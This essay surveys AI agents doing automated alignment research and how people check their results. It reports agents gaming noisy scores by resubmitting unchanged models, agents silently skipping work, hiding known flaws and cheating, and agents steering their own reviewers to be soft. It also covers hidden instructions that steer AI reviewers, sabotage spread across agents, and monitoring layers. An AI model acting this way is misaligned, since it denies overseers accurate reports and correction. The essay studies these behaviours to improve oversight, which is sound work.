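These steps mostly govern how an agent documents and submits its work. They leave the choice of method open, unlike the fixed workflow that held agents back in the April project. The papers also let the director, who cannot rerun 1,601 methods, read about the promising ones.

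### What the agents achieved

The agents improved the score on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The winning scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so the held-out tests are more informative. On those tests, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. Tests with Petri also showed an improvement for almost every failure and conversation length.

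The team then tried the selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out tests remained. This is encouraging, particularly after a method from April failed to help Claude Sonnet 4. But the larger models were still small, with at most about 33 billion parameters.

The best methods also beat experienced researchers' best proposals on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, although the researchers had no chance to revise their proposals. Agents did about as well whether or not they started from a human idea.

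Across the ten runs, agents reached an average of about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. On the two failures where the team audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, a mid-ranked method was nearly as safe as the winner. For deception, the median method scored 5.4 on Petri and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the noise. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure can't show whether returns really flatten. Still, if the score is rising only slowly on the second day, a director might do better to stop the run and spend the remaining budget on new tests.

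The most ambitious experiment tested whether a model could align one slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To keep costs down, the team let Sonnet 5 create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution's dataset had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

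That is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but the comparison favors the agent. The 65% comes from the same audit the agent was trying to score well on, whereas Anthropic's production training has to address far more than ten failures. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were also close in general capability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, so the experiment provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

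### Side effects that passed the check

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the team tested every method on 300 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts whose instructions a program could check. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

This was less strict than it sounds. With so few questions, each interval extended about six points in either direction, so the intervals separated only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under the methods for all ten failures. For five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination), the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, and all five methods passed. The agent working on deception had even added training examples to protect instruction-following. The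 reward-hacking method also lowered the maths score by 10 points.

Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise is a poor explanation for all ten. If training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall by chance about one time in a thousand. Some runs used the same untrained model as their baseline, so the results aren't fully independent, but the ten drops together are still much stronger evidence than any single one.

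Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The paper acknowledges that the check can only rule out a collapse. It is also worded more cautiously than the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, and the paper says "largely preserving" general capabilities where the blog version says "preserving".

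Directors should expect winning methods to end up near the limit they set. Agents keep the highest-scoring method that passes, so if giving up some ability improves safety, selection alone will favour methods that give up most of what the limit allows. This happened with over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, in the experiments on ten failures at once. The team rejected methods that measurably increased over-refusal, and the best accepted method for the 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

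The over-refusal limit did at least rule out methods that raised the score by making the model less helpful. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method closed more than twice as much of the gap as the best permitted one (scores of 48 and 22 out of 100), but it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. The team had also foreseen that a model producing gibberish would look harmless and that a model might behave well only because it recognised the audit, so they added a check for each.

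For the capability check, a director could first set the largest acceptable loss and then choose the number of prompts. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so catching a five-point loss under the same rule would take nearly six times as many prompts, or about 1,150. That may be too slow for every attempt, but the director could run the larger test only on the finalists. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would also help, because it removes the noise from some prompts being harder than others.

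### Agents that settle on one method

On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In both cases, the agents picked an approach that already dominated the literature.

The setup probably encouraged this, since all five agents read the same survey and leaderboard. But sharing results seems to improve the score. On sycophancy, when the team stopped agents from seeing each other's results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3% over the same number of attempts, though this compares only one run of each kind. The agents also weren't completely stuck, since on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty they switched to a different training method partway through, once it performed better.

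Convergence may be fine if the director only wants a working fix, but it is a bigger problem if the director wants to know which approaches work, because 150 variations on one technique provide almost no evidence about the alternatives. Giving agents different starting points kept their approaches different in April, but in an August test on jailbreaks the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

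Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety in two runs by letting agents train a method only if a judge model rated it surprising enough given the existing literature. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Both novel methods did at least as well on the agents' benchmarks as the winners from ordinary runs. Under Petri, the novel power-seeking method was far safer than the ordinary one, but the novel sycophancy method was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. There was only one such run per failure, but the results are a reason to fund an occasional unconventional run, provided the director judges it on a test the agents haven't worked on.

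### When agents follow the score and ignore the purpose

After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods were among the study's reported results.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed cheating only when the limits were very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still cheated in the same ways.

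Explaining the real goal in the brief may not be enough either. A reader who commented on Arcadia Impact's post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* had told an agent that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test, and that the visible score was only a proxy. The agent still used the last 13 of its 20 submissions on the same algorithm with different random seeds.

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the score accidentally became useless. The agents had to plant in a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way. The team thinks the agents worked toward the task's purpose because they could no longer raise their score. That is plausible, but the three runs involved very different tasks, so it would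 be rash to conclude that agents do better without a score.

The least successful run asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post, which a judge model scored. The agents noticed that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting nearly identical text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the researchers asked for good science, the agents still prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score. A director who finds a mistake like this in the brief may do better to correct it and restart the run than to send further instructions. The brief also told the agents which conclusion to argue for, and the researchers suspect this contributed to the agents' behaviour, since the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

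## Checking a single AI-produced result

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has cut a small model's sycophancy from 40% of test conversations to 25%. It supplies a chart, a plausible explanation and a folder of code. The brief was sound and no monitor flagged the run, but the director still has to decide whether to believe the result.

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, since a result that fails one of them doesn't need the rest. The effort estimates below are rough and apply to experiments as small as those in the August study, where each training run took about half an hour.

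| Step | Error it catches | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the claim with the data | Invented numbers, faulty examples, missing results | An hour or two of reading |
| Compare the write-up with the code | Smaller datasets, shorter training, swapped components | A few hours for a person, or little money but many false alarms for an AI auditor |
| Rerun with new random seeds | A lucky training run | One full training run per seed |
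| Apply a held-out test | A lucky pick among many methods, or a method that fits the quirks of one test | Building a second test, which loses value each time someone uses it to choose a method |
| Look for a duller explanation | A real effect with a different cause | Hours or days of expert thought, plus control experiments |
| Test on another model | An effect peculiar to one model | Little for another small model, a lot for a production model |
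| Decide how far the conclusion reaches | A true result that someone stretches too far | No computing, but a judgement that is itself hard to check |

### Comparing the claim with the data and the code

The first check is to trace each important number in the paper back to the file that produced it, which can catch very basic errors. Beel and colleagues (2025) studied The AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana that carries out whole research projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the system's 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Today's agents write much better code, but the check is still worth doing because it takes little effort. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't do it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*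 (2025) points out that an AI reviewer with only the paper couldn't tell if an agent had fabricated every ablation (a test that removes part of a method to see whether that part matters).

It also helps to work out the best score the data allows. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two research systems an invented classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect method would disagree with the flipped labels, so it should have scored only about 80% or 70%. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had cut down the datasets or made up new ones, rather than using the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention the changes to the data.

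Comparing the write-up with the code catches changes that don't stop the program from running normally. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce machine learning papers. Some agents silently reduced the dataset or the training time, and some replaced a failed component with a lookup function that already held the answers. Others ran a method at such a small scale that its advantage disappeared, then concluded that the method didn't work. So a director should check discouraging results too, at least before abandoning a line of work because of them.

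Yu and colleagues' remedy is to write down the required data, components and measures before the run, and have software compare the code with that list. For example, if a program runs out of memory, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at a time but not to shrink them. This check works best for reproductions, where a published paper describes what the code should do. In new research, the only description may be the agent's own, which is a good reason to freeze it before training starts, as the August team did.

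Smaller mismatches between a paper and its code are harder to see. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding them, describes a program that maps two values into the range from 0 to 1 before using them, contrary to the paper's description. A reviewer might read both the paper and the code carefully and still miss this. A reviewer who noticed it would still have to find out whether it affected the result.

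Company directors have an advantage over journal reviewers because they can keep everything. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

### Why the best of many results looks too good

A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. In the sycophancy example, running five new seeds would take about two and a half hours of processor time. If the new runs gave sycophancy rates between 36% and 41%, the original 25% was probably luck.

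Luck becomes a much bigger problem when an agent tries many methods and reports the best. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the 150 scores will be, on average, about 2.6σ above the true score. If σ is 3 points, the winning method will look, on average, nearly 8 points better than it is.

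This can happen without cheating. Any particular method has only about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ above its true score, but the chance that at least one of the 150 does so is 1 − 0.977^150, or about 97%.

Measuring the winner again removes the inflation in its score, because the favourable noise that put it first doesn't carry over and the new noise is zero on average. The director should use only the new number, since averaging it with the old one would keep half of the inflation.

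The winner's score is less inflated when the methods really differ in quality, because part of its lead is real. If the methods' true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the expected inflation is about 2.6σ² / √(σ² + τ²). With τ twice as large as σ, this is about 1.2σ. If the measurements are equally noisy, an agent that searches among very different ideas therefore produces more trustworthy winners than one that tries 150 variations of the same idea.

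New seeds alone may not be enough. They remove the luck of the original training run, but a method that happens to suit the original test conversations will keep that advantage if it is tested on them again. A held-out test with new material fixes this, provided the director doesn't also use it to choose among methods. If the director tests ten equally good methods on the new material and picks the one with the highest score, that score will again be too high, by about 1.5 standard deviations of the new test's noise.

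Research systems can also make this kind of selection before a person sees anything. Luo and colleagues had two systems choose among five candidate projects, then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The swap raised the share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 chose that project from 0% to 49%, and the share for Agent Laboratory from 1% to 10%. Test scores should play no part in this choice, because a score used to pick a project is no longer an independent test of it. The finished paper would include only the chosen project, but a reviewer can find the rejected ones in the logs.

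### Duller explanations and the reach of a result

A reproducible result can still be misinterpreted. The model in the example might flatter less because it now disagrees with everybody, or because its replies are too short to contain much flattery. A director can test the first possibility by adding cases in which the user is right and checking whether the model still agrees.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an AI-run project whose main finding became a mundane explanation of why its method failed. The project tried to detect jailbreak attempts by asking a model the same thing several times, on the theory that a malicious prompt creates conflict inside the model and makes its answers vary. The method failed because well-aligned models tend to refuse in nearly the same words each time. The detector classified prompts with consistent answers as safe, so better alignment made detection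 worse.

This step has no natural end, since a clever reviewer can always think of another explanation. A reviewer can reasonably stop when the remaining explanations would all lead to the same decision.

Testing on another model checks whether the effect depends on some peculiarity of the first. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected in August passed this test on larger models, but the April method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Testing on a second small model would have been much cheaper than testing on Sonnet 4, but less informative if the aim was to improve production models.

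If the sycophancy result survives all this, the director can say that the method reduces certain kinds of flattery in two small models, in conversations like those in the tests. Whether it would do so in a much larger model, after months of further training, is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. (Combining this result with others into a safety assessment brings further errors, even if every individual result is correct.)

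### Overselling

The steps above mostly concern what an agent reports, but what it leaves out can also be a problem. Ryan Greenblatt describes this in detail in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a known paper and run some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its output, typically parts that were harder and that a program couldn't easily check. But when Greenblatt asked such agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they usually answered right away that they hadn't.

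Other cases followed the same pattern. Agents built a set of questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed a neat sample and said nothing was wrong, but it immediately identified the flaw when he asked if there were any issues. In another project, several agents worked on ways to raise a score, and another agent merged them. The merging agent knew that one approach was blatant cheating but didn't make this clear, so Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combination.

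A separate AI reviewer helped, but the agents' write-ups sometimes persuaded it too, occasionally even when it was told to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Runs with cheating could also get better reviews than honest runs that had achieved more. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.

These observations suggest some cheap habits for a director:

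- Ask directly what the agent skipped, changed or failed to finish.
- Start the reviewer separately, and tell it not to trust the write-up.
- Say what would count as cheating on this particular task.

The account is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says these problems are probably more common for him because he uses AI on difficult tasks with long autonomous runs. In some cases it is also hard to tell whether an agent was misleading or just incompetent. Newer models have since replaced both versions of Claude.

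Still, some measurements point the same way. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The rates for ordinary research should be lower, because these tasks could not be completed honestly.

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard to check as his own. He thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Much of alignment research fits this description.

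### How often reviewers find the flaws

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an AI auditor could find faults in AI-written papers. They looked for four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misuse of measures, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, adding some of the faults by hand. From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. (Liu and colleagues quote 53.7% and 81.5% for this audit, perhaps from a later version.)

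That is a large improvement, but the auditor with full access still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects, while catching 78% of the faulty ones. Half of the projects in the test were faulty. If only one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 of every 100 projects and wrongly flag 27, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model would probably do better.

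False alarms can also come from out-of-date knowledge. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written for a conference on AI-produced research, Claude Code correctly found that a submission contained no experimental results. It also flagged the use of GPT-5 and o3 as a warning sign, on the grounds that OpenAI didn't offer models with those names, although both were already available.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured missed errors more directly by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, the best single system, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a director's money is better spent on different models. The seven errors every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that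 the paper reported all its measures.

This weakness is worrying because, in Greenblatt's experience, agents that oversell their work do so mostly by leaving things out. A reviewer can compensate by starting from the brief and checking that the report covers every requirement.

Expert judgement is available for ordinary science. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, often because they lacked information about a subfield's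 conventions or lost track of material across long files.

Criticisms by two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. So a second AI reviewer will probably add less than a second person would, although Litvak found that pooling several models helps a lot.

GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning cost about 30 cents per paper in Litvak's test, but it made 704 comments on ten papers. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. At that pace, a person would need about 11 hours per paper to check GPT-5.5's comments. A director could sort them faster than that, but the director's time would still cost far more than the model.

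Both studies used papers written by people, and Litvak's errors may not resemble natural ones, so we can't tell from them how often experts would catch the errors in AI-written alignment research. Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers that agents had written about experiments that never took place. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers, according to Liu and colleagues, and some raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

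### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

People also publish many wrong results, and science has mostly coped. Carlsmith bases his optimism about experimental alignment research on this record, since further experiments can test the predictions of claims in that field. He adds that the immediate goal is research at the level of top human experts, so reviewers wouldn't yet need to judge superhuman work. Bowkis and colleagues respond that self-correction has worked well in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, but less well in psychology. They also give reasons to expect reviewers to miss AI errors in particular.

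Training for human approval is probably the most important of these. If raters reward research that looks right, training removes the errors they notice and leaves those they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Carlsmith's reply works well when an experiment can show that the reviewer is wrong, since persuasive writing doesn't improve a method's score on a test the agent has never seen. It works less well for decisions about what to test and what to leave out.

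Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so this is partly a difference of degree. But Carlsmith acknowledges that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI. The scientific record he relies on comes from scientists who could usually assume good faith in each other, and Greenblatt's experience suggests that a director shouldn't assume it of AI agents.

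Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested has access to the file name, it could reveal the test's purpose. The style of a text might leak information less obviously, since models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues.

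Carlsmith's reply is somewhat persuasive here because a reviewer can catch the effects of a strange mistake without anticipating it. Nobody predicted the hacks in the April project, but the team found them. Repeating an experiment won't help if the repeat uses the same revealing file name, though, so a different person should run the second test, or it should at least use a different setup. Once people know about a mistake like this, they can add it to a checklist. The danger is greatest for new kinds of experiment and new models, where nobody has had time to learn what goes wrong.

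The third reason is that methods for aligning much more capable systems might rest on arguments people can't follow. This is a problem for some safety claims about situations that nobody can test safely, because the argument may be the only reason to believe that a result carries over to them. It matters less for many empirical claims, which people can test without understanding why they hold. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a director can measure a fall in sycophancy without understanding its cause.

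Joshua Clymer suggests a way around this in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Graders would reward agents for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. They wouldn't need to know the right answers. Developers could then check whether the skill transfers to research by withholding, say, all alignment research since 2020 and seeing how much of it the agents rediscover.

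One commenter replied that AI "slop" is worrying because it is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work, so graders might reward it by mistake. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle problems should find them, to the extent that people can identify such problems during training. The proposal also requires agents that aren't badly misaligned, and Clymer accepts that developers would first need research good enough to rule out serious misalignment.

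## Overseeing more work than people can read

Checking one result properly can take a person from an hour to several days, and agents now produce results much faster. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a system called FARS that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers by itself. Starting on 12 February 2026, it produced more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours, day and night. If a careful check took one person a full day, nine or ten people would have had to work every day to keep up.

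### How much review limits the speedup

The ceiling that Kwa described for faster coding is a case of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. Let h be the fraction of the original work that people still do at the old speed, and let s be how many times faster everything else becomes:

overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

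If people still do a fraction h of the original work, the overall speedup stays below 1/h, however fast agents do the rest. When people do 10%, the limit is ten. Agents that do the rest ten times as fast give an overall speedup of 5.3, and agents that do it a hundred times as fast give 9.2. With the slower agents, the human part takes up slightly more than half of the total time.

Suppose all of that 10% is review. The limit of ten holds only if reviewing a given piece of work takes as long as it used to, which may be optimistic when nobody on the team wrote it. If review took twice as long, h would be 20% and the limit would drop to five. A tool that let people review twice as fast would raise the limit to twenty. Reading only one result in five would raise it to fifty, but four-fifths of the work would go unread, and the formula doesn't account for any loss of quality.

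### Code review at Anthropic

Software engineers ran into this problem early because they already had a rule that someone else should read each change. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that code review had become a bottleneck. Reviewers were skimming many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, instead of reading them closely. Anthropic is more cautious about AI development as a whole in *When AI builds itself*, where it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

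Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer, in which several agents look for bugs in nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A review takes about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026), and the tool found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but the true rate of false alarms could be higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. The tool cannot approve a change, so a person still has to.

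More comments don't necessarily mean fewer failures, so Anthropic also examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. That is a real gain, since good engineers had missed all of these bugs, but about two-thirds would still have reached users.

Reviewers are also easier to evaluate on website bugs than on research. A bad bug eventually breaks something, and engineers trace the cause. A flawed alignment experiment may never cause a visible incident, so nobody has a similar list of past mistakes to test reviewers on. One substitute is to create mistakes deliberately. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether the company's normal oversight detects the sabotage.

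### Losing track of the agents

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda from 2026, describes researchers who already struggle to manage a handful of agents and fail to notice when those agents reward hack. It draws on its author's own experience and conversations with others, but people at the large companies describe something similar. One Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon says people there have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one produced, though they were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

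The agenda distinguishes work towards a fixed goal, such as raising a score, from exploratory work, where a researcher follows a hunch without knowing where it leads. Exploratory work is harder to supervise because it branches. Suppose agents investigate four possible explanations for a model's odd behaviour, and each explanation leads to five more experiments. If an agent mislabels the data at the start of one branch, all five experiments in that branch are worthless, and someone who reads only the fifth experiment will have trouble tracing the error.

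A supervisor therefore needs to know which paths the agents took, which they abandoned, which they never tried, and why. A finished write-up may contain little of this. The agenda recommends that people guide agents at the important decisions instead of reviewing everything at the end. This should catch errors while they are easy to fix, but it also takes up people's attention. If 50 agents each asked one question a day and each answer took ten minutes, answering them all would take more than eight hours. The agenda also says that tools for this barely exist.

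### What each way of coping gives up

Suppose a team's agents deliver 100 write-ups a week, ten of which are seriously flawed, and the people on the team have time to check only ten of the 100 thoroughly.

| Response | What happens to the 100 write-ups | What the team gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read everything | Agents wait for people, or people skim | Speed or depth |
| Sample at random | People check ten and find one flawed write-up on average | The chance to catch most individual errors |
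| Triage by risk | People check the ten that look most doubtful or matter most | Flaws in work that looks routine |
| Use other AI models as reviewers | Models read all 100 | Some independence, because reviewer and author may share blind spots |
| Ask for fewer, better write-ups | Agents submit ten | Information about what the agents left out |
| Step in only when something looks wrong | People read whatever sets off an alarm | Problems that set off no alarm |

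Reading everything still makes sense for a small number of decisions that would be hard to reverse. For the rest, teams will probably combine several of these responses, such as AI review and triage. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested would flag about 35 of these 100 write-ups, eight of them correctly. If people checked ten of the 35, they would find about two flawed write-ups, compared with one from a random sample of ten. With this auditor, they would still miss about eight.

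Triage also needs a signal that separates good work from bad. Pal and Mueller built a triage tool for FARS and tried it on 103 of the papers. An automated reviewer had scored about 76% of these between 5.0 and 6.0, which counted as acceptable. Sorting by score doesn't help much when most scores are close together, so Pal and Mueller suggest that people concentrate on borderline papers and unusually novel ones. They also found that low-scoring papers more often had weak baselines and too little statistical validation. But the scores and the criticisms came from the same automated reviewer, so the pattern may only show that the reviewer was consistent. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review.

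In *No. 036*, a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) summarises one team's account of a protein design competition in which the team had one agent review the others' work. The review helped, but it didn't guarantee correct results because the agents shared assumptions. Torres also mentions cases in which hidden instructions in published figures could steer AI reviewers.

A team that relies on AI review should therefore spend some of its own time checking write-ups that the AI reviewer passed. In the example, the 65 unflagged write-ups would contain about two flawed ones. If people checked three unflagged write-ups at random each week, they would find about five flawed ones in a year. That isn't many, but without these checks the team would not know what its reviewer was missing.

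The simplest response is to limit the number of write-ups. The preprint server arXiv recently capped how many papers one person can submit (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). A research director could allow each agent one write-up a week. The agents would then have to choose what to submit, and the best of many results tends to look better than it is. A cap is therefore safer if agents also keep a complete log of what they left out.

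Stepping in only when something looks wrong takes the least human time. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption. Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was at the third step, where people manage only by exception, and was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the hundreds or thousands of agents running.

At that point, safety depends on whether the alarms cover the right problems. An alarm that monitors one agent at a time can miss a problem that exists only across the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into failures of the whole system. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* describes a deliberate version, in which several agents each contribute a small part of a sabotage and no single action looks suspicious.

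### A thousand agents and no researcher

People can safely leave a lot unread if something else can check it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to read it. It is quicker to test a compiler by seeing what it can compile, and this one could build the Linux kernel on three types of processor.

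In November 2026, 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, as described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). In September, dozens of agents had needed 11 days and a researcher's direction to do the same. The November agents worked without a researcher's direction. They started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, some definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. One lead agent split up the work, and the 999 helpers claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. The only further prompting was 19 automatic messages that gave the lead the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going.

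The run may have involved up to 28,700 agent-hours. A supervisor who spent one minute reviewing each hour would have needed about 12 weeks of full-time work. Anthropic instead used several layers of automatic supervision, since it doesn't consider any single layer sufficient to contain a team of agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

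These layers control what agents do to the computers around them, while the proof checker establishes whether the mathematics is right. Martin concludes that teams like this can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries, which seems right for work that a program can verify. But most alignment research has no equivalent of the proof checker, so a thousand agents could stay within every safety boundary and still produce misleading experiments.

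Even in mathematics, people still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the one they care about. Torres describes an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the two didn't match. People may also want to know why a result is true. Torres reports that mathematicians have organised a project to extract a readable argument from a verified proof that nobody yet understands.

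### Comprehension audits

The responses so far are all ways of deciding which work people should examine. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues instead proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work have to explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to stop using the work until they can.

Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a completed experiment with its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors ideally come from outside the company but have access to its code and records. They choose a contribution and study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team may use AI to find and display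 files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.

Somebody present must be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work, though no single person has to know everything. The standard is highest for the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions made along the way. For findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. The auditors are supposed to judge what people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

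A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal testing. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals aren't supposed to face any penalty.

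Bodkin and colleagues give two fictional examples. In one, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the highest-scoring one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the program ignores runs that stop early. In fact the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a version whose run crashed could still score highest. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

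In the other example, an engineer sees a strange result, reruns the test and reports the second result without finding the cause of the first. The engineer's reasons for discarding the first run are weak. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer knows what happened and can discuss what was wrong with the decision. A pass shows that somebody understands the work, but the work may still be wrong, so somebody has to check the result separately.

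### How many audits are enough

If a fraction p of all contributions would fail an audit, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each audit misses the problem with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If people don't understand 25% of the work, 17 audits all miss it with probability 0.75^17, or about 0.8%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for different levels of confidence:

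| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The total amount of work barely affects how informative a sample is, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Seventeen audits are about as informative for a company with 20,000 contributions as for one with 1,000, so sampling is attractive when output is growing quickly.

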